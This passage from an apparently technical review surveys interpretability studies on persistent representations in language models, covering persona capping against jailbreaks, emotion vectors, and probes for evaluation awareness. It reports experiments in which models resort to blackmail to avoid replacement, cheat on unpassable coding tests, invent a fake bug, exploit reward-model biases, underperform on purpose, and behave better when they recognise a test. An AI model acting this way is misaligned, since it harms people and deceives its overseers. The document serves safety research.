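On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. Performance didn't fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum by comparing settings on these same tests, so the results might be somewhat worse on new ones.

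They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new form of AI consciousness, and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it was more measured about AI consciousness and didn't reinforce the delusion. In another conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised signs of serious distress.

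These results show that the axis affects behaviour, but they don't show whether the model carries its persona between replies or infers it again each time, because capping would work either way. They also don't show at which tokens the persona matters, because Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token. The method assumes that the axis keeps the same meaning throughout a conversation. This may not hold, since directions for factual truth can reverse partway through.

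## Emotion: a direct search for a state present at every token

A character's mood should outlast the sentence that reveals it. Someone who has just lost a job is still upset while ordering a coffee, even if nothing in the order shows it. Psychologists call this emotional inertia. According to the research that *SCoPE* (2026) reviews, past emotions help to predict later ones, although the effect fades as people return to a baseline. Tracking a character's mood should therefore help a model predict what the character says next. Emotion is also easier to separate from wording than a persona is, because a writer can make a character hide a feeling or talk about something else. Researchers at Anthropic used this separation to search for an emotional state present at every token of a character's speech. They didn't find one they trusted, although emotional information clearly reaches later text.

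### How Anthropic built the vectors

An emotion vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents one emotion. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) computed 171 of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including "afraid" and "worthless". For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. It was told not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances.

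The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over all the stories for an emotion $e$ to get $\bar h_e$, subtracted the mean over all emotions, and removed directions that vary in unemotional text:

$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)\Big(\bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}\Big)$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal components that account for half of the variance in a set of neutral dialogues. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

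Averaging over whole stories should favour anything the model represents throughout a story. But when the researchers projected the original stories onto the vectors, the values were generally highest where the text showed or implied the emotion.

The vectors differ mainly in whether the emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. Their first principal component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports similar correlations in two open models, up to 0.76 in Apertus-8B and up to 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B, so this structure isn't unique to Claude.

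The vectors also affect behaviour. In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72%. Adding "calm" at the same strength reduced it to zero.

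Sofroniew and colleagues also used programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. Changing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −10% to +10% raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one task, the steered model cheated without any visible sign of desperation, so an emotion vector can change a model's behavior without making its wording emotional. In an unsteered run of the same task, the "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed and fell when a cheat passed the tests.

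### Emotion after the words that reveal it

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion carries over into later text, using a message about a ten-year marriage in which things had been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. Both versions then continued in identical words about a big anniversary party. In early layers, the "happy" reading differed between the versions at "hard" or "good" but hardly at all afterwards. In late layers, a small difference continued through the description of the party, then became large at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply.

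This is a small version of the nurse and florist design, so the difference must come from the first sentence. But the shared text is only about 20 words, and its subject is related to the first sentence, because an anniversary party means something different to a couple in difficulty.

In another pair of messages, a user felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller. For the larger dose, the "terrified" reading rose in late layers even though the user sounded happy, and the difference again peaked at the colon. The reading therefore reflects the danger the model infers as well as any mood the user expresses.

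The model seems to set the tone of its reply at the colon. Sofroniew and colleagues chose eight prompts in which the user's feelings differed from those we would expect in the reply. They compared emotion readings at the last token of the user's message, at the colon, and averaged over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The reply's readings correlated at 0.87 with those at the colon and at 0.59 with those at the user's last token. This suggests that the model prepares a tone just before it replies, much as it forms its working representation of a task at the last colon. If it simply carried one emotional state from the user's message into its reply, the two correlations should be about equal.

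The clearest sign of retrieval comes from 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions and a later statement mentioned both people again. When the text referred back to a calm friend as "her", the "calm" reading at that word was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the reading for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model therefore had each emotion available for the right person without keeping both active at every token. It may have retrieved the emotion when needed, or it may have recomputed it from the original sentence, which named each emotion outright.

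### Five kinds of dialogue

The story vectors come from text in which the character's emotion is relevant to nearly everything. Some other direction might represent a character's mood even when that mood is irrelevant. To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which a preamble states how a character feels before the character speaks. In one preamble, Cameron has missed another promotion and is desperate about medical bills. The character might then talk openly about the problem, pretend to be calm, chat about a neutral subject, tell a story, or discuss someone else's feelings.

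The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on activations from the character's own turns to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. They tested it on a held-out tenth of the data, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Did the instructions for writing the dialogue include the emotion? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | Yes | 71.3% |
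| Hides it behind a different emotion | Yes | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | No | 38.6% |
| Tells a story with a different emotion | Yes | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | Yes | 82.6% |

The 38.6% for neutral topics is the most informative result because the researchers attached a preamble to an existing neutral dialogue, so the dialogue's wording shouldn't depend on the emotion. In the other four conditions, a language model wrote the preamble and dialogue together. Its word choice could have revealed the emotion it was supposed to leave out, and the researchers report no surface-text baseline. The classifier also did worse when characters expressed their emotion than in three of the conditions where they didn't, which is odd because open expression should be the easiest case for a classifier that detects an underlying mood.

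Still, 38.6% is nearly six times the rate expected from guessing, so some information from the preamble evidently reached the neutral dialogue. To test whether the classifier had found a general representation of mood, the researchers ran it over a large collection of natural documents and examined the passages with the highest readings. These passages contained little discernible emotion, and readings were very low overall, whereas a direction for lasting mood should be strongly active in, for example, a long story about a grieving widow.

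Sofroniew and colleagues therefore declined to call this a persistent emotional state. They suspected that the classifier had overfitted to quirks of its training dialogues. This could easily happen, because logistic regression can use any consistent difference between the 15 classes, however small. The held-out dialogues wouldn't have revealed this, because they came from the same five recipes.

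A classifier could identify a hidden emotion by detecting that the character is avoiding it, even if the model doesn't represent a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues built separate vectors, which they call emotion deflection vectors, from 21,000 dialogues like Cameron's, in which the character feels one emotion and displays another. These vectors responded when a character denied or avoided an emotion that the context implied, for example by saying "I am not angry". Steering with the sadness deflection vector made a bereaved character say that he was fine. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, whereas a vector for suppressed anger would probably have increased it.

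### What the search could have missed

A model might still track a character's mood in a form this classifier can't detect. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the representation could be nonlinear, or that it could be implicit in the key and value vectors, from which attention retrieves it when needed. In the second case, a probe could find the mood in the residual stream at some earlier position, but not at every token.

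A linear classifier could also fail because the same emotion lies along different directions in different contexts. Sofroniew and colleagues found one such case. They generated dialogues with a random emotion for each speaker, then computed one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. Each set was much the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, but the two sets were nearly orthogonal. While the assistant replies to a frightened user, the reading along the ordinary "afraid" vector could therefore be low even if the model represents the user's fear along another direction.

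That second direction may partly represent how to respond, because steering Sonnet along the fear version of it produced reassurance. Both speakers' emotions were evident in what they said in these dialogues, so the experiment doesn't show that the representation of either emotion would persist without new cues. The researchers also found no set of directions used only for the assistant's own emotions. The same vectors worked for characters called Person 1 and Person 2, which resembles Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that the model reuses the Assistant Axis to represent the user.

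Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether emotion is the right thing to look for. Emotion vectors may capture only part of a richer representation of the situation, including how many options remain or whether anyone is watching. The vectors would overlap with that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language.

In a case Peiris cites, Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during its real attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial approach. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that these readings follow the stage of the task, since the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about. The example is inconclusive, because a person can also feel satisfied with a proof that turns out to be wrong. But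 if Peiris is right, a model could represent its predicament throughout a context along directions that no emotion vector covers, and a search organised by the names of emotions would miss it.

### A user's emotion during a long reply

In two small open models, by contrast, a user's emotion stayed decodable for hundreds of tokens. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) gave Qwen3-4B and LLaMA 3.2-3B messages in the style of Reddit posts, each labeled with one of six emotions or "neutral". The models wrote replies of up to 512 tokens. Zhang and Zhong trained a probe to identify the emotion of the user's message from the activation $h_k$ at the $k$-th token of the reply. The probe, a small neural network, also received $k$, so it could adjust if the signal changed form over the reply.

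Probe accuracy declined over the first 400 tokens, at a rate that depended on the emotion. It held up longest for anger and fear and fell much sooner for joy and surprise. It also fell faster for disgust than for anger, although the probes separated those two poorly.

To explain this pattern, Zhang and Zhong propose that replies to angry or frightened users keep up a calming or sympathetic tone, while replies to happy users briefly acknowledge the good news and move on. This explanation suggests that the probe may be detecting the reply's wording.

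The paper reports no surface-text baseline for the probe, but another of its experiments gives a rough idea of what one might show. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, classified the emotion that each reply expressed. Averaged over the seven labels, its classification matched the user's emotion in 44% of replies from Qwen3-4B and 38% of replies from LLaMA, compared with 14% for guessing. These figures probably understate how much the wording reveals, because the larger model classified the reply's own emotion instead of guessing the user's. For instance, only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages were classified as angry, but an apology is also a good clue that the user was angry.

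The differences in decay are uncertain too. A classifier still outputs an emotion after the signal fades, so its default emotion will appear to last longest. Qwen3-32B also made mistakes when it labeled the data. For example, one message in the paper labeled "sadness" reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

A better test would adapt the nurse and florist design, with the same neutral reply after an angry message and after a joyful one.

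### Emotion over the course of a story

In story experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, emotional readings closely followed the plot. Their probes used Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token of each sentence to predict the model's own ratings of six emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and eventually rescues them. The happiness rating fell and the sadness rating rose, then both reversed by the end. In *Meandering on Manifolds*, an account of the same work, the interpretability company Goodfire describes the activations as moving along a curved surface from one sentence to the next.

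These readings behave like a variable that the model updates fairly quickly. They don't show whether the model keeps track of a character's mood, because the ratings concern the whole story so far, and a hero could go on grieving while the story as a whole becomes happier. They also come only from the last token of each sentence, so they don't show what happens at the tokens in between, which could be different, especially if the model summarises each sentence at its final full stop.

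When Bigelow and colleagues steered along the probe directions at a single layer, later layers cancelled the change, and they had to steer across seven layers to affect the ratings. We would expect this if the model can infer the emotion again from the text. However, steering at one layer did work when they used the difference between average activations instead of the probe's weights, so the cancellation may have more to do with the probe directions than with the model inferring the emotion again.

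### When the words stay the same

Visible wording probably explains much of the persistence that Zhang and Zhong found, but emotional information can also reach later tokens without it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) added vectors for pain, sadness or fear to Llama and Qwen models while they read a task and answered it. Ferrara then stopped steering and asked the models in a new turn whether anything had changed. In almost every case, they named the emotion no more often than they would have from their altered answers alone. Yet a linear probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98 to 100% accuracy.

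The probe result alone is weak evidence because the steered answers differed in wording. In a stricter version, Ferrara kept the text identical in every condition and trained the models to report which vector was active. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered correctly on all 40 tasks held out of training. They could have learned which vector was active only by attending to earlier activations.

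Berg and Kaiser (2026) found in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* that stored emotion can also affect a later choice. Valence means how positive or negative a state is. In one experiment, a model wrote six passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", without any steering. The researchers then reprocessed the same text, adding a positive or negative vector only at the turns about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The visible text was the same each time, but in five of seven models the choice shifted towards a zone with positive steering and away from one with negative steering. Stronger steering produced larger shifts, and random vectors had much smaller effects.

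In both studies the researchers added the emotion to the activations, so we don't know how often models store emotion this way in ordinary conversations. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model represents the valence as a property of the zone. The model then seems to retrieve that property when the zone is named again, much as Sonnet's "calm" reading rose when the text returned to the calm friend. A lasting mood seems a less likely explanation, because it would make both zones more appealing or both less appealing, and so would largely cancel out of the choice between them. The effect was also about the same size when the passages described another person's visit.

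## Whether the model represents that it is being tested

Whether a conversation is a test doesn't change partway through, so a model could keep a judgement about this from the first clue to the last reply. Researchers call recognising a test evaluation awareness. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Probes can distinguish tests from ordinary use in many models, and removing representations of artificiality changed what one model did in a safety test. But most of these studies read activations at one token, at a random sample of tokens or as an average over tokens, so they show that the recognition is present somewhere in the context without showing that it lasts.

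If a developer accidentally leaves part of a marking scheme in a prompt, the transcript looks like a test to any careful reader, but the model may not represent it as one in its activations. Even if it does, it may not write anything about it. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether the transcript looks like a test, whether the model represents it as one, and whether the model says so.

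### What a transcript gives away

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how much finished transcripts look like tests. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, then asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about where a transcript came from. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 (guessing gives 0.5), and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest.

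These scores measure how well the model can tell whether a transcript is a test when asked. They don't show whether it would consider this unprompted while working on a task.

The judgements also depend on which model wrote the transcript. When six models judged real coding conversations produced by each of the six, the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least like tests. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with the judge model barely reduced the effect. A probe that separates test transcripts from real ones could therefore be detecting one model's writing style.

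### Probes averaged over a prompt

To look for the distinction in activations, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built probes for Llama 3.3 70B. The one they relied on came from multiple-choice questions such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". At every layer, they subtracted the average activation at the answer letter in one version from the average in the other, which gave a direction $\hat v$. They then scored new prompts by averaging the projection over all $T$ tokens:

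$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat v^\top h_t$$

This probe reached an AUC of 0.816 at layer 23 on short prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which are labelled as tests or ordinary use. A random direction scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598. The probe therefore isn't merely detecting length or punctuation, but it could still be detecting particular words, since none of these baselines uses the words of the prompt. When Nguyen and colleagues inspected individual tokens, they found that the probe sometimes gave test-like scores to mathematics questions from real users.

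The same probe classified most prompts as tests in three of four datasets designed to test deception, including 94% of the prompts about deliberate underperformance and all of those about insider trading. This could mean that the model recognises safety tests, or that these prompts share vocabulary and structure with other tests.

Steering gave little evidence that the model uses these directions. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which reduced its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested real deployment recovered 83% of it. The model could evidently use information about its situation, but steering along the probe directions didn't supply that information in a form it used.

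### Does the signal grow with model size?

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They again averaged the projections over each prompt and reported the best layer. In their results, the signal rises with model size along a power law. However, they included only two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 and one of GPT-OSS. They also excluded Alibaba's Qwen models, which didn't fit the trend, because they suspected these models had been exposed to benchmarks.

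In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more model sizes within each family. Manek computed the direction at the answer letter, as before, and averaged the scores over all prompt tokens except the start marker. The test set contained 200 prompts from tests and 200 from ordinary use. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test or from ordinary use.

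| Model | Best probe AUC | Depth of best layer (1 = last) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
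| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUC has a margin of error of about 0.05. Gemma's decline from 0.756 to 0.586 is therefore unlikely to be noise, and it contradicts a general power law. The probe scores don't predict whether a model can say which prompts are tests. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest AUC, but its answers were no better than chance, though only 60% of them were usable.

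Manek suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, which would make it available in earlier layers. A simpler explanation is that the best probe in this model used activations that encode only the identity of each token. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 should mean the first layer, and Manek read the residual stream before each layer's attention. The average of such activations summarizes the prompt's vocabulary, and a direction computed at an answer letter could encode only the difference between "A" and "B".

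Yet this probe scored 0.754, higher than any layer of the 7-billion-parameter model. It is in effect an accidental surface-text baseline. On these prompts, wording alone can evidently produce scores similar to those researchers have attributed to evaluation awareness.

The results also depend on formatting. For GPT-OSS 20B, Chaudhary and colleagues found a much higher peak with the standard chat template than with two alternatives. They also rated models by the distance of the AUC from 0.5, so a direction counted equally whether it gave tests consistently higher or lower scores. Manek likewise warns that the sign of the averaged score has no fixed meaning. These results show that the two groups of prompts differ along some direction, but not that the model classified the tests as tests.

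Memorisation of the benchmark seems a less likely explanation. When Manek gave the models the first 60% of a question, their completions bore little resemblance to the rest.

### What models represent and what they write

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, read activations only at the last token of the prompt. They computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether this direction distinguished WildChat prompts, which come from real conversations, from prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. The AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they studied, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. Random directions scored about 0.5.

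The matched pairs make it less likely that the direction simply encodes a topic. But MASK prompts often ask the model to play a role and defend a false statement, while WildChat contains all kinds of ordinary requests. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in topic, style and length. They also cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that prompt format can confound such probes. They don't report how well a classifier could separate the prompts by wording alone, so we don't know how much of the separation depends on the model.

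For one model, Nemotron 49B, the result depended on which tokens were used. At the last token, the probe worked only in the earliest layers. Averaging over the prompt also separated the two groups in the middle layers, but with an AUC of about 0.3, which means the probe tended to rate the tests as more like real use than the real-use prompts.

The researchers sampled three replies to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and a judge model scored each reply for signs that the model thought it was being tested. A score of 0 meant no sign, and a score of 3 meant that the model changed its answer because it thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0. The correlation between this score and the probe's reading never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction correlated with the score at least as strongly as the probe did.

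This weak correlation doesn't establish that representation and speech are separate. All 1,000 prompts were tests, and very few replies mentioned being tested. If 5.4% of replies mentioned it, as for Qwen3 8B, and the probe ranked these above the others 70% of the time, the correlation would still be only about 0.16. It would therefore be hard to tell a fairly informative probe from a useless one in this data.

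Steering towards the evaluation side made some models mention tests more often. It raised the average score by about 1.5 points for Qwen3 8B but only 0.2 for Olmo3 32B. We would expect some increase even if the direction represented only the topic of evaluators, because steering along it would make the model more likely to write about them.

Olmo3's developers released versions from successive training stages, so Heidari and colleagues could check when the signal appears. The base models, trained only to continue text, already separated the two groups of prompts. Fine-tuning on example replies improved the separation, and later training changed it little. The direction after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the base model's direction in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Between the later stages, the similarity was at least 0.998.

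Written awareness developed less steadily. In the larger model, the share of replies with any sign of it rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% after training to reason. In the smaller model, it rose from 0.5% to 3.7% after fine-tuning, then fell to 3.2% after training to reason. The larger model's internal direction stayed almost the same during training to reason, despite the rise in written awareness.

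These percentages depend on the scoring instructions. With a looser 0-to-100 scale, the same judge scored 57 to 67% of the fine-tuned Olmo models' replies above zero. In most of the disagreements the researchers examined, the model reasoned about its assigned role without mentioning a test.

### Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which helped to explain why Claude switched to Russian, doesn't need a direction chosen in advance. Its first part, the verbaliser, starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation. The second part, the reconstructor, starts as a copy of the model's earlier layers and tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimises

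$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

where $h$ is the activation, $V$ is the verbaliser, $z$ is its explanation and $R$ is the reconstructor.

An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explained 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the verbaliser for explanations that led to better reconstructions, then raised this to 60 to 80%. A penalty for drifting too far from the initial style helped keep the explanations readable. The training does not directly reward true statements, which may be why NLA explanations contain made-up details.

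For Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, excluding tool calls, and explained the activation at each token separately. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if another model judged that at least one explanation referred to a test. In the scenario where an assistant could blackmail the executive who plans to replace it, an explanation described a constructed scenario designed to manipulate the model, although the model's written reasoning in that transcript never mentioned a test.

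The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it was being tested. In internal coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate in these sessions could be as high as about 14%, so evaluations that only just exceeded 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

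The researchers also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a formal chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The rate of unspoken awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within noise. The comparison controls for topic, because the task stays the same, but not for format, because the rewriting removes the formal style that a format detector would respond to.

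The grader also counted explanations that named a benchmark, such as one describing a "GPQA-style question". A model could recognise a benchmark question without representing that it is being tested, so some of the measured awareness may be recognition of a type of text.

Adding a direction for being tested to the model's activations raised the measured rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Both effects occurred even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. The NLA's reading therefore responds to changes in the activations as well as in the prompt.

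### What the Jacobian lens found

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is the method that revealed "orange" while Claude copied a sentence about a painting. It relies on the fact that a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, changes the final-layer activation $y_s$ at that position and later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

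$$J_\ell = \left\langle \frac{\partial y_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \right\rangle_{s \ge t}$$

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this average and convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_{\ell,t})\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. Averaging over many contexts keeps the general tendency to say a word and removes effects specific to one prompt. The lens covers only concepts with single-token names. The part of an activation it describes never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so a concept the lens misses may still be present in the rest of the activation.

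The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it read the emails in the blackmail scenario. The top words included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it reached the plan to shut it down. The lens output also included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

Training a model as an assistant seems to make such assessments appear earlier. When a user described taking a dangerous dose of Tylenol, the lens on Sonnet produced "unsafe" and "WARNING" while the model was still processing the message. At the same word, the lens's top entries for the base model were "pain", "now" and "feels".

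To test whether recognising the scenario affected behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet's middle layers at every token. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Reasoning says it is a test | Attempts blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71% | 0 of 180 |
| Directions removed | 3% | 13 of 180 |

The drop from 71% to 3% is partly built into the method, because the lens finds the directions that make a model say these words. The change in blackmail is better evidence, since none of the words refers to blackmail. Recognising the scenario as artificial seems to have prevented some of the blackmail, but in most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds after the directions were removed. Because they were removed at every position, the experiment can't show whether the model relied on a continuous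 signal or on a few tokens.

To measure this on a larger scale, the researchers built a score that compares the lens readings for "fictional" and "simulation" with those for a hundred unrelated words. They applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 on the evaluations from the NLA study. The average score fell on all 11 evaluations when the prompts became more realistic, and eight of the drops were statistically significant. Ten of 16 evaluations scored higher than ordinary chats, and 12 scored higher than coding sessions.

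These two words don't refer only to tests. In another experiment, "fictional" often ranked high at the start of Sonnet's replies when it played a character other than Claude. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one, and it stayed near the top throughout the passage where the model hesitated. So a word can persist in the lens because the model is representing its own fabrication rather than whether it is being tested.

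### Presence at a token and persistence across a task

None of these studies tracks a model's recognition that it is being tested across the tokens or turns of a long agentic task, so they measure whether that recognition is present but not whether it persists. Probes that average over a prompt can't measure persistence, for the same reason that turn-averaged SAEs can't, and a probe at the last token reads only one position.

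The NLA's sampling rule has a similar problem. If explanations referred to a test at 1% of a reply's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include at least one of them 39% of the time. At 5%, it would include one 92% of the time. So the rate across transcripts could be high even if the signal were absent from nearly every token.

One result from the blackmail scenario suggests that the signal may be brief. Awareness of being tested showed up in fewer transcripts through the NLA's explanations than through the model's own writing. The explanations didn't mention a test even at tokens right next to the words in which Opus 4.6 identified the scenario as one. If the model kept an active judgement that it was being tested, those tokens should have been among the easiest places to find it, so either the judgement wasn't present in the activations there or the NLA failed to report it.

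The lens experiments come closer to measuring awareness of being tested over time. The researchers scored about 94,000 positions at the start of Opus 4.6's turns in audit transcripts. The NLA flagged 198 of them, or 0.2%, as showing unspoken awareness, and the lens score separated these from a sample of the others with an AUC of 0.853. But the paper pools the positions. Plotting the scores by turn within each transcript would show whether awareness lasts, fades or returns when a new clue appears.

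The lens's top word tends to stay the same from token to token much more than chance would predict in the middle layers, but hardly does in the early layers. How long words persist seems to depend on the text. When Sonnet read a list of animals followed by a list of colours, animal words stayed in the readout throughout the first list and mostly disappeared within a few words of the second. If recognising a test works the same way, "fake" could disappear from the readout once an agent starts reading ordinary code, even though the agent could still retrieve the judgement later.

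The model has attention heads suited to this kind of retrieval. The researchers selected the 1% of middle-layer heads whose weights copied lens directions most strongly and faithfully, then switched them off. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words remained, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5% of positions, but in the experiment with injected concepts such as "lightning", the rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. These heads evidently help carry some content from earlier tokens to later ones, although nobody checked whether that includes the model's recognition that it is being tested.

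Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a related case in which a single earlier token affected the model's answer. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The NLA's explanations included both the reward for even numbers and the possibility that this was an alignment test. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of the bracket that closed the line of code, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference at that bracket alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind.

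An edit at one position had this effect, which suggests that the model retrieves the information when needed rather than carrying it continuously. However, the prompt is very short and states the reward outright. The experiment also changed what the model thought the reward was, not whether it thought it was being tested.

A signal that appeared throughout a task could come from the model's weights and not from memory, as with a persona that fine-tuning has changed. One experiment with the lens used a model trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's replies, even for questions such as 17 times 23, though nothing in those conversations had suggested either word. Neither word ever appeared for a baseline model. Training could likewise make a model constantly represent that it might be in a test.

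A version of the nurse and florist design could separate these possibilities. An agent would receive one of two long coding tasks that are identical, including the agent's replies, except for one early line. That line would be a fragment of a marking scheme in one task and an ordinary project note in the other. Researchers could subtract one set of activations from the other, which would remove any constant suspicion and any effect of later topic or format. They could then measure how far into the task the difference remains readable, and vary the strength of the cue to see whether the reading changes in proportion, as it would for an ideal observer. They could also block attention to the early line just before a decision that depends on whether the task is a test. If the agent's choice still differed between the two versions, the later tokens must have carried the judgement.

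## When a direction changes its meaning during a conversation

Much of the evidence so far depends on directions that researchers found in one kind of text and used in another. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for medical work on short introductions and then runs it on the nurse's whole conversation. If the reading drops during the cake recipe, the model may have stopped representing her job, or it may be representing her job along a different direction. A steady reading can also mislead if the direction has come to represent something else. A direction for factual truth can reverse within a few turns, so that false answers score higher than true ones.

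### Scoring both answers to a question

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They wrote the assistant's reply to each question themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the rest for testing.

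To follow the direction through a conversation, they appended the questions after each exchange and calculated a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{-}$ is the non-factual answer, and $\phi$ is the regression's score, which is higher for answers that look factual. The margin is positive if factual answers score higher overall and negative if non-factual answers do.

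Take two invented questions about chakras, which some Indian religious traditions describe as centres of energy in the body.

| Question | Answer | Score before the conversation | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a hospital scan detect a chakra? | No (factual) | 3 | −2 |
| | Yes | −2 | 1 |
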